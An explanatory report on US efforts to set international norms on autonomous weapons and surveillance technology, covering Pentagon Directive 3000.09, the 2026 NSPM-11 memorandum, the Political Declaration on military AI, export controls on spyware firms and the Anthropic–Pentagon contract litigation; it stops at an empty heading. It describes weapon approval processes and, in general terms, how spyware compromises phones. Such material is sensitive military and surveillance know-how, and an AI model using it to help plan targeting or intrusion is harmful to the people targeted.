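# US leadership in setting international norms on autonomous weapons and surveillance technology

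## What are these technologies, and what counts as an international norm?

Since 2012 the United States has tried to shape how governments use autonomous weapons, which can pick and attack targets without a person choosing each one, and surveillance technology, which lets a state watch people through their phones, internet traffic or street cameras. It has written rules for its own forces, asked other states to accept voluntary standards, and cut some surveillance companies off from American goods and money. It has also opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2025 and 2026 it withdrew from or loosened several of the efforts it had started.

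No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or spyware, but older law applies to both. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. Human rights law protects privacy. Governments disagree about what rules, if any, to add.

### Weapons, and software that advises on targets

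The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) wrote the most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon system. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the current version of a 2012 directive, defines it as a weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human" from the 2012 phrase "human operator" but still defines an operator as a person, so the change matters little.

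Such weapons predate the debate about them. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American warships, has been in service since 1980. In automatic mode it searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, identifies threats, tracks them, fires at 4,500 rounds a minute and then assesses whether it has destroyed them, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). More than twenty other states have adopted it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that militaries have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning worries people because it could let weapons work against more kinds of target in more crowded places. But the definition does not require AI, and some classifications include landmines, though the Pentagon's directive excludes them.

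The word "select" can mislead. Sari explains that people are usually assumed to set a target profile in advance, and the machine then searches for a match. For example, an officer might choose a type of armoured vehicle as the target and send a drone to find a particular one in a certain valley.

With a semi-autonomous weapon system, a person also chooses the particular vehicle. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of a "fire and forget" missile, which guides itself after a person identifies the target and launches it. The operator may also choose a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a given model. This distinction can be hard to apply in battle. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the hypothetical example of a commander who sends a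 drone swarm against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search for them one by one, it is unclear whether a person has still selected the targets.

People in the field often talk about a "loop" instead. A human is in the loop when choosing each target, on the loop when watching and able to stop the weapon, and out of the loop otherwise. The Congressional Research Service treats supervised, on-the-loop weapons as a separate category from autonomous ones, but the directive's own glossary counts them as autonomous. Under the glossary's definition, Phalanx is autonomous even when a sailor is ready to shut it off. Changing a weapon's mode can also move it from one category to another. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard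 and Bruun, 2025) describes the American Patriot missile battery as an example. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, but in "auto-fire" mode the battery engages by itself.

States have never agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons. The closest is a June 2026 working text by the chair of the UN expert talks in Geneva, quoted by Sari, which describes weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no action from the person operating them. States also disagree about how much a person must do. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't fix a level, because a ship's crew with seconds to react is in a different position from a drone unit over a town. Many supporters of a treaty want "meaningful human control" over each use of force. This is meant to be the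 stricter standard, though Just Security describes both phrases as ambiguous.

AI decision support software sorts intelligence and recommends what to do, including whom or what to attack, but does not fire weapons itself. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which grew out of a project that began in 2017, searches video, satellite images and radar data for possible targets and shows them to staff. More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier may attack at once, whereas a person would have to believe and act on the same mistake by Maven before it caused harm. How much protection this gives depends on that person. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement, can reduce the human to a passive approver.

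The law on weapons, the Pentagon's directive and the Geneva talks all apply to autonomous weapons, but mostly not to recommendation software. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should widen its definition of autonomous weapons to include software that selects targets and directs the weapons that strike them. Otherwise, it argues, the rules will cover a drone but not the program commanding it.

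### Surveillance tools

Commercial spyware is software that companies sell to governments for secretly taking data from phones and computers. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group. Spyware usually enters a phone through a software flaw that the manufacturer has not yet fixed. Some attacks work only if the owner taps a link, while others require no action from the owner. Once installed, spyware can copy messages on the device, where encryption no longer protects them, and turn on the microphone or camera.

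Network interception uses equipment inside a telephone or internet company's network to copy traffic as it passes. Many countries require operators to have this equipment so that police with a warrant can listen to a suspect's calls. It can also be used without a warrant to monitor a whole population or block websites. Encryption hides the content of most messages, but usually not who contacted which service and when.

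AI-assisted video surveillance connects cameras to software that recognises faces, number plates or types of behaviour and compares them with a watch list. Cities had cameras for decades before this, but the cameras recorded far more footage than the police had staff to watch. The software removes that limit because it checks the footage automatically.

None of these tools is a weapon, and governments often use them on their own residents in peacetime, so the law of armed conflict seldom applies. They are also hard to tell apart from ordinary products, since a shop and a secret police force can buy the same camera. In one respect they are easier to regulate than weapons, because private companies sell them, often across borders, and those companies need suppliers, investors and banks.

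### Kinds of rule

An international norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave. Some norms are law, but many are not. A government can promote a norm abroad through several instruments, which differ in whom they bind, who checks compliance, and the consequences of a breach.

A treaty, or legally binding instrument, binds only the states that join it. Treaties vary widely in how compliance is checked. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing body of inspectors who visit factories, while the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, has none. A state that breaks a treaty violates international law, and other states may demand redress or take limited countermeasures. Few such cases reach a court, and in practice the consequences are mostly political.

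The CCW grows by adding protocols, each on one kind of weapon. It decides by consensus, so one state can block a proposal by formally objecting, even if a large majority supports it. Before the November 2026 review conference, for example, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States, Russia and other military powers opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the conference could not adopt it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW's 128 parties agreed only to hold further expert talks in 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and left its legal form open.

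A new protocol would have bound only the states that chose to accept it, so an objector blocks the others from agreeing in that forum on a rule it could have declined to join. The argument for consensus is that it keeps the countries with the most advanced weapons in the negotiations. States that lose patience can negotiate elsewhere. They did so for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

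A political commitment is a public promise by a state that is not legally binding. One example is the US-led Political Declaration on military AI, for which the Congressional Research Service counted 58 endorsing states in November 2024. Unless the text provides for something more, each endorsing state judges its own conduct, and a state that breaks its promise faces embarrassment and perhaps loses some of its partners' trust. Governments can make these commitments quickly because no single objector can stop the rest from going ahead. An American president can endorse a declaration, and a later one can abandon it, without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate needed to ratify a treaty or anyone else's approval.

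Export controls legally require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers most of the rules for items with both civilian and military uses, and its agents investigate violations. A company that breaks the rules risks heavy fines and the loss of its right to export, and individuals can go to prison. American controls apply more broadly than most countries' because they still cover American items when a foreign buyer resells them, as well as some foreign-made products that contain American parts or rely on American technology.

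The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which nobody may export American items without a licence. A committee from several departments, including State and Defense, adds a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. For many listed organisations, officials presume that they will refuse a licence. After NSO Group was listed in November 2021, an American supplier needed a licence to send it a computer, and investors and lenders had a public warning. NSO could still sell Pegasus, and the listing did not freeze its bank accounts or forbid Americans to buy from it.

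Financial sanctions go further. When the Treasury Department sanctions a company or person, it freezes any property they have under US jurisdiction and forbids Americans to do business with them. Foreign banks also have strong reasons to comply, because they would lose much of their business without access to the dollar. The Treasury can fine firms that break the rules, even by accident. The State Department can add visa bans on individuals, and sometimes on their families.

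Finally, a state can make a rule for itself and hope that others copy it. Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon. Pentagon officials check compliance, the chain of command handles breaches, and foreign governments have no standing to complain. The United States can also rewrite the directive alone. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that.

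### What it means to lead

"Leadership" in this field can mean writing the text of a norm, persuading other states to join, adopting the norm at home before others do, or imposing consequences for violations. A government can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

Governments with many specialist lawyers and diplomats and practical experience of the technology have an advantage in drafting, and the United States has plenty of both. The phrase "select and engage" now appears, with small changes, in the definitions used by the International Committee of the Red Cross and the chair of the Geneva talks. This is some evidence of American influence, but similar wording does not prove that anyone borrowed it from the United States, and both definitions leave out the American idea of "appropriate" judgement.

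Alliances give the United States an advantage in recruiting other states to a norm. It has defence treaties with most of Europe and with Japan, South Korea and Australia, among others, and allies that expect to fight beside American forces have a practical reason to adopt compatible rules. It is less clear that this influence extends to the states whose conduct causes the most worry.

The Pentagon's strongest claim to leadership is that it went first. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (ASDNews, 2023), the department called itself a "global leader" in the responsible use of weapons with autonomous functions and pointed to its 2012 directive. The department was praising itself, but the directive did come early. Its example also matters because the United States accounted for more than a third of the world's military spending in 2024, so a rule for its forces alone covers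 a great many weapons.

American power over surveillance technology and autonomous weapons differs most in enforcement. Surveillance companies around the world depend on American chips, software, cloud services and dollars, so the US government can hurt even firms that don't operate in the United States. It has much less power over a foreign army that lets its drones choose their own targets. Export controls can make the parts harder to get, but US agencies can't fine foreign commanders for letting a weapon operate autonomously.

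The main initiatives, American and foreign, came in this order.

| Date | Initiative |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | Pentagon Directive 3000.09 |
| May 2014 | First CCW expert meeting on autonomous weapons |
| November 2017 | First session of the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts |
| October 2019 | Entity List additions: Chinese video surveillance companies |
| November 2021 | Entity List additions: NSO Group and other hacking-tool companies |
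| December 2021 | Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative |
| January 2023 | Revised Directive 3000.09 |
| February 2023 | First summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), The Hague |
| March 2023 | US executive order on commercial spyware; joint statement on spyware; Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy |
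| February 2024 | Pall Mall Process on commercial hacking tools (Britain and France) |
| September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action |
| December 2024 | UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239 on military AI |
| April 2025 | Pall Mall Code of Practice for States |
| June 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 |
| November 2026 | Seventh Review Conference of the CCW |

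## What rules does the United States set for its own autonomous weapons?

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows the military to build and use weapons that choose their own targets, including weapons that attack people. The weapons must be lawful and pass their tests, and senior officials must approve them twice unless an exemption applies. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike, though people often describe it in one of those ways.

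The Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch called for a ban. The directive was meant to reduce failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement". This is an attack that hits someone or something the commander did not intend to hit, or that harms bystanders more than the law and the commander's orders allow.

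The U.S. Department of Defense revised the directive in January 2023, partly because it has to reissue or update its directives within set periods. Its announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, also cited a decade of changes in the department and the world. The new text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), kept the basic design of the old one. It added the Pentagon's principles for AI, set up a working group to help the senior reviewers, and exempted one more kind of defensive weapon from their review.

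### Duties that apply to every weapon

The central rule requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". The glossary does not define "appropriate", though it does define "failure", "fielding" and "operating state".

Reviewers have to check that the military's planned use of a weapon leaves room for human judgment. A commander can exercise some of that judgment hours before an attack by choosing the type of target, the area and the length of the mission. Nobody has to look at the particular target before the weapon fires. Pentagon officials decide, weapon by weapon, whether the commander's earlier choices are enough.

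The directive requires a weapon to finish its attacks within an area and a period that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop attacking or get further instructions from the operator. The controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the person performs, which the machine performs, and how to switch functions on and off. The people who authorise or operate the weapon are bound by the law of war.

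The services must test the weapon realistically, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody predicted. If the weapon uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. After later software changes, they must run more tests to make sure that no important safety feature has been damaged. These duties apply even to cheap weapons that the Pentagon buys through fast-track programmes.

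The directive gives no maximum error rate. It requires "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, and it makes a senior research official responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds. According to the glossary, minimising failure does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". This is reasonable for a military, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but it leaves the department to decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

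The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the programmes it assesses, must approve operational test plans for major programmes and any others the office oversees. If a small drone falls outside that group, the military service buying it may largely judge its own tests. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to cut its staff by about half.

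### Which weapons need senior approval

Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions must pass two reviews, each by three Pentagon officials who must all approve. The officials in the first review, before formal development, are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. In the second, before the weapon enters operational use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The directive gives no role to anyone outside the Pentagon.

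The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons, some defensive weapons that an operator supervises, and autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. The defensive exemptions apply only when the targets are objects, so an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets and uses lethal force always needs senior approval.

| Weapon | Senior review? |
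|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a ship the operator has chosen | No: semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | No: local defence of a crewed ship |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from attacking drones | No: the exemption added in 2023 |
| Jammer that chooses enemy radars by itself | No: non-lethal force against equipment |
| The same ship's gun, rebuilt so that nobody can intervene | Yes |
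| Drone that searches for a type of vehicle and attacks what it finds | Yes |
| Sentry gun that selects and shoots people by itself | Yes |

Whether a weapon is exempt depends on how officials classify it. When they decide that one is exempt, the directive calls for a written record of the decision before development and again before fielding. The working group, with members from the policy, legal, testing and military staffs, can advise on doubtful cases, but only when a service asks.

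The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in "cases of urgent military need". Any of the three under secretaries, or the vice chairman, may request a waiver. The directive does not define "urgent" or say when a waiver expires. The testing duties and a separate duty to conduct a legal review still apply, because they are outside the part of the directive that the deputy secretary may waive.

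### One drone, from design to battlefield

Suppose the Army wants a drone that finds missile-launcher trucks with its camera and attacks them by itself. A commander will mark a 20-by-20-kilometre area on a map and give the drone 90 minutes to search it.

The Army first has to classify the weapon. The drone is autonomous because the commander has chosen only a type of truck, leaving the drone to select the particular trucks. Giving an operator a video feed and an abort button would not exempt it, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence and this drone searches for targets to attack.

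Engineers can work without senior approval until formal development begins. That happens at a set acquisition milestone for the largest programmes and after a preliminary design review for the rest. Before then, the Army can build prototypes and fly them on a test range.

The Army then sends its request to the Pentagon's policy office, where reviewers examine the design. They check whether the commander can set limits on the drone's area and operating time, and what happens if it is still following a truck when the time limit expires. A mobile crane may look like a launcher from above, so the design and the plan for using the drone must account for the risk to bystanders. The Army must also show how it will protect the drone from hacking, test it, and apply the AI principles. Lawyers complete a preliminary review.

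If the three officials approve, development begins. A realistic test would include tactics a sensible enemy would use, such as parking launchers under nets, building decoys and jamming the drone's signals. If the drone keeps mistaking cranes for launchers, the engineers have to correct it and test it again.

For the second review, the Army must present results, not just plans as in the first. Tests must have shown how the drone performs under realistic conditions and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour. Operators need training that covers the drone's limits, and the Army needs a way to notice when battlefield conditions no longer resemble those of the tests. After the lawyers finish their review, the three officials decide whether the Army can issue the drone to soldiers.

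Approval covers only this job, and a use that differs "substantially" from it needs new approval. If the Army later wants the same drone to hunt pickup trucks in a town, it would probably have to go through both reviews again, because both the targets and the surroundings have changed. A routine software update would need testing but probably no new approval. Some changes will be harder to judge, because even a modest change to an algorithm can alter what a drone recognises.

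If an operator instead looks at the video and marks a truck for the drone to fly into, the drone is semi-autonomous. It needs no senior review, although the Army must still test it and check that it is lawful. A drone that can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes does need the review.

The directive does not require the Pentagon to tell the public when it has approved, refused or waived anything, so outsiders have little means of checking how strictly officials apply the published rules.

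### Principles for AI, and a list of prohibited uses

The directive requires AI in weapons to follow five principles that the defense secretary adopted in February 2020: military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These principles also apply to the Pentagon's other AI, including software that recommends targets, which the directive mostly leaves out.

For the launcher-hunting drone, "traceable" would mean that the relevant staff understand how it works and can examine the data and methods behind it. "Reliable" would mean that the Army has defined the drone's job and tests it at that job throughout its service. "Governable" would mean that people can disengage the drone or switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. Under the other two principles, people remain responsible for how they use AI, and the department commits to taking "deliberate steps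 to minimize unintended bias".

Few people would object to these principles, partly because they are so general. The directive assigns two offices to turn them into "concrete, testable requirements". Several of the same ideas appear in the Political Declaration on military AI that the United States asked other governments to endorse.

President Biden tried to set firmer limits in October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25. It told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, while a companion framework prohibited some uses. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising constitutional rights such as free speech, to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on a person's immigration status. They could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained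 staff. They also had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Some entries on the list, such as a ban on using AI to "unlawfully" suppress speech, repeated existing law. Others banned uses that might have been legal. The list did not prohibit autonomous weapons, which Directive 3000.09 continued to govern.

### The June 2026 memorandum

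On 5 June 2026, President Trump replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026). In it, Trump argues that earlier administrations slowed AI down with "undue bureaucracy" while rivals deployed it with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. He also rescinds the 2024 memorandum's "associated guidance", which includes the list of prohibited uses.

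NSPM-11 has a much shorter list of prohibitions. Agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Their use of AI must also respect the Constitution and the laws that protect Americans' privacy, and commanders and agency heads are accountable for this.

The clause adds little to surveillance law, because unlawful surveillance was already prohibited and an official with the power to authorise a programme can usually make it "authorized". It has some use as a reminder to staff that a new tool does not give them new legal powers, but it does not replace the 2024 bans on uses that the law might allow. Trump also ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex, each within 90 days. Some of the older limits may survive in those documents.

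Trump ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 without telling the Pentagon whether to keep the human-judgment standard or the senior reviews. The new version must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the memorandum's general policy, which favours rapid adoption of AI but also calls for it to be reliable and controllable.

The Pentagon's 90-day deadline fell on 3 September 2026. As of early December no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read, and they cannot tell what, if anything, has changed. The annual reviews that Trump also ordered could help keep the definitions up to date, as Just Security urged in July, but they also give officials a chance each year to loosen the rules. The department meanwhile has a strong interest in moving fast, because its new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating by October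 2027, as *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, tried by contract to forbid the Pentagon from using its AI in autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon permits. The dispute over whether a supplier can set such a limit went to two courts.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the limits Anthropic placed on the Pentagon's use of Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies have used the model since 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for the Pentagon to allow uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but kept a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on mass surveillance of Americans. The ban was purely contractual.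 Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its AI. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told officials in a memorandum to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic took its position on weapons because it believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible new kinds of monitoring that "existing law was not written to address". It accepted that the government, not a private company, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

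The Pentagon argued that the law should set the limits and that no vendor should be able to veto a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in March that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war and that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, which supports the Pentagon's position, argues more narrowly that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations, whatever its motives.

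The Pentagon and Anthropic each have a point about who should decide. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law, so under an "all lawful uses" clause the Pentagon could relax it and then put Claude into weapons that the old version would have blocked, and Anthropic would have no say. But Anthropic is unelected, and if every supplier wrote its own terms, the rules for American weapons would vary with the software inside them.

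On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth's letter of 3 March made the designation formal, citing a power Congress had created to deal with adversaries who might sabotage or spy on military systems.

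Anthropic sued on 9 March in California and in Washington, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. While both cases were pending, Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy in a memorandum, NSPM-11. It requires national security agencies to make sure that no company can block, disable or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

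Judge Rita Lin in California ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given Anthropic no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. It also counted against the government that on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here." Lin overturned the designation and granted a permanent injunction, but stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

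In the Washington case, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled the other way. On 25 September it voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the second statute, a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. The majority judges had suggested their reasons at the hearing in May, when Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

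Unpredictability is an odd reason to exclude one company, since it applies to every large language model, including those the Pentagon still buys. It is also close to Anthropic's own reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The majority's position makes more sense as deference to the secretary. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

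On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees to rehear the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, even though Lin rejected the much broader orders of February.

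### What Congress has done

Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Members of those committees may therefore learn of a new directive before the public does.

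The dispute with Anthropic has led to at least one attempt to limit the Pentagon's power over suppliers. Next year's defence appropriation bill would bar officials from labelling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the July hearing in California. The bill would protect a company that refuses to supply AI for autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon could still buy from one that agrees.

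A 2026 Senate proposal would write requirements for human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons into law. If it passed, a defense secretary could no longer remove those requirements by reissuing the directive, and a later president would need Congress to repeal them. How much the law constrained the Pentagon would depend on its wording. If it only repeated the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment," the standard would be more permanent, but officials would still decide what "appropriate" means.

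## What does the US-led declaration on military AI ask of states, and how was it negotiated?

The United States turned much of the Pentagon's AI policy into a list of ten measures and invited other governments to adopt them. It published a draft of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and launched a revised version with 45 other states that November. The measures cover how a military should build, test and supervise AI. They are not legally binding, and they don't ban any weapon or require a person to approve each attack.

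The Declaration covers much more than weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, say its subjects include payroll, recruitment, promotions, intelligence analysis and software that advises commanders. It therefore applies to target-recommendation software such as Maven. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration, and Jenks advises the US Army on the law of war. They wrote to promote the text, but their commentary is a useful guide to what its drafters meant.

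### The ten measures in practice

Suppose a state that has endorsed the Declaration buys software that searches drone video for enemy artillery and recommends targets to an officer. The government should already have ensured that its armed forces adopted the Declaration's measures as policy. Outsiders can easily check this if the government publishes the policy, but the government may keep the details secret.

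The declaration asks governments to take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to make sure that their militaries will use AI lawfully. Steene and Jenks mention training and systems for reporting violations as other possible steps, so a government without a formal review could still claim to comply. Governments seldom publish their legal reviews, so outsiders may know that a country reviews its weapons but not what it concluded about a particular one. The declaration also asks governments to consider how AI could help them protect civilians, but they can do this without acting on the idea.

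Under the Declaration, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". The Declaration doesn't define the term, but software that helps choose artillery targets would surely qualify. Steene and Jenks give the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 as an example of such oversight. They also point out that the measure doesn't cover the use of AI, so senior officials don't have to follow how the software performs in a war. Outsiders couldn't tell from a published review procedure whether officials had studied the evidence or just signed the form.

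The declaration asks states to give the software an explicit, well-defined use and to design it for that use. Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, explained in the department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024) that Washington did not want countries to buy AI and then use it for something it was not designed to do. An army would run this risk if it moved the artillery software from open farmland to a city without adapting it. Outsiders have a better chance of noticing a breach of this requirement, because journalists can sometimes establish where a military used a product and compare that with what the manufacturer advertised. A government can make the comparison useless by defining the use very broadly at the start.

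Testing should cover the software's defined use and continue for as long as the military keeps it. If the software keeps learning after delivery, the state should check that its safety features still work. The declaration sets no pass mark for these tests. Steene and Jenks say that tests should become more rigorous as the consequences of failure grow, which is sensible but lets each government set its own standard.

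States should also have safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch a system off when it behaves in unintended ways. A safeguard can itself be autonomous. Steene and Jenks give the example of software that monitors a space rocket and destroys it if something goes wrong, because software can react much faster than people. Outsiders might infer from an accident that testing was poor or a safeguard was missing, but only after the harm has happened.

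States promise to take "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias. For instance, if most of the artillery software's training images came from one country, it might mistake another country's farm machinery for guns. The pledge is limited to unintended bias because militaries sometimes want a bias. Steene and Jenks describe promotion software designed to favour officers from a branch the military wants to expand. An outsider would usually need the training data or the test results to detect either kind of bias.

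The auditing measure asks a state to make its methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation transparent to its own "relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks say that nobody outside the state's defence establishment has to be able to inspect them. Militaries have a good reason for this secrecy, since an enemy who knew how the software recognised artillery could learn to disguise its own. But it means outsiders have to rely on what the government tells them.

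Under the declaration, relevant personnel should exercise "appropriate care", a phrase so loose that almost any military could claim to comply. People who use AI or approve its use should have enough training to judge when to trust it and to resist automation bias. An outsider could review a training syllabus but could not check whether a tired officer questions the software's recommendations.

In *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (Arms Control Today, 2024), interviewers asked Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, about reports that Israel used an AI system called Lavender to identify targets in Gaza without careful human review. She declined to discuss the reports but agreed that states should take steps to prevent automation bias. Israel had not endorsed the Declaration. Even if it had, the public would probably still have learned about Lavender from journalists,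 because the Declaration has no inspectors and no procedure for complaints.

Besides the ten measures, AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) contains six promises about follow-up. Endorsing states promise to implement the measures, keep discussing and refining them, encourage other states to join, announce their own commitment, and "release appropriate information" about what they have done. This last promise gives outsiders their best chance of checking whether states follow through, but it has no deadline or required format, and each government decides what is appropriate.

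### Earlier agreement among allies

American officials had spent several years preparing their allies for these ideas. In September 2020, seven months after the Pentagon adopted its five AI principles, its AI office started the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum where defence officials from 13 countries, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Australia, could compare how they were introducing AI. Finland and Sweden took part although they had not yet joined NATO. The Partnership didn't negotiate rules, but because of it, officials in these countries already knew the Pentagon's approach and one another when the State Department circulated a draft.

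In October 2021, NATO members agreed on six principles for using AI in defence: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. A note in the American Journal of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), describes them as substantially similar to the Pentagon's principles and treats the Declaration as an international version of both sets.

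The sentence on bias is a small piece of evidence for this. The Pentagon's principle and the American draft of February 2023 both refer to "deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias, while NATO's principle and the final text refer to "proactive steps". Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, reads the change as a sign that states should address bias before it appears. But the allies may just have preferred a phrase they had already accepted.

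When most NATO countries endorsed the Declaration, then, they were agreeing to ideas they had accepted two years earlier. This helps explain why so many joined at once. It also makes their signatures weaker evidence of the Declaration's influence, because they might have followed similar rules anyway. Some countries that knew the ideas still didn't sign. Depp counted Norway, a member of both NATO and the Partnership, and Israel, a member of the Partnership, among the absentees in March 2024.

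### From the February draft to the November text

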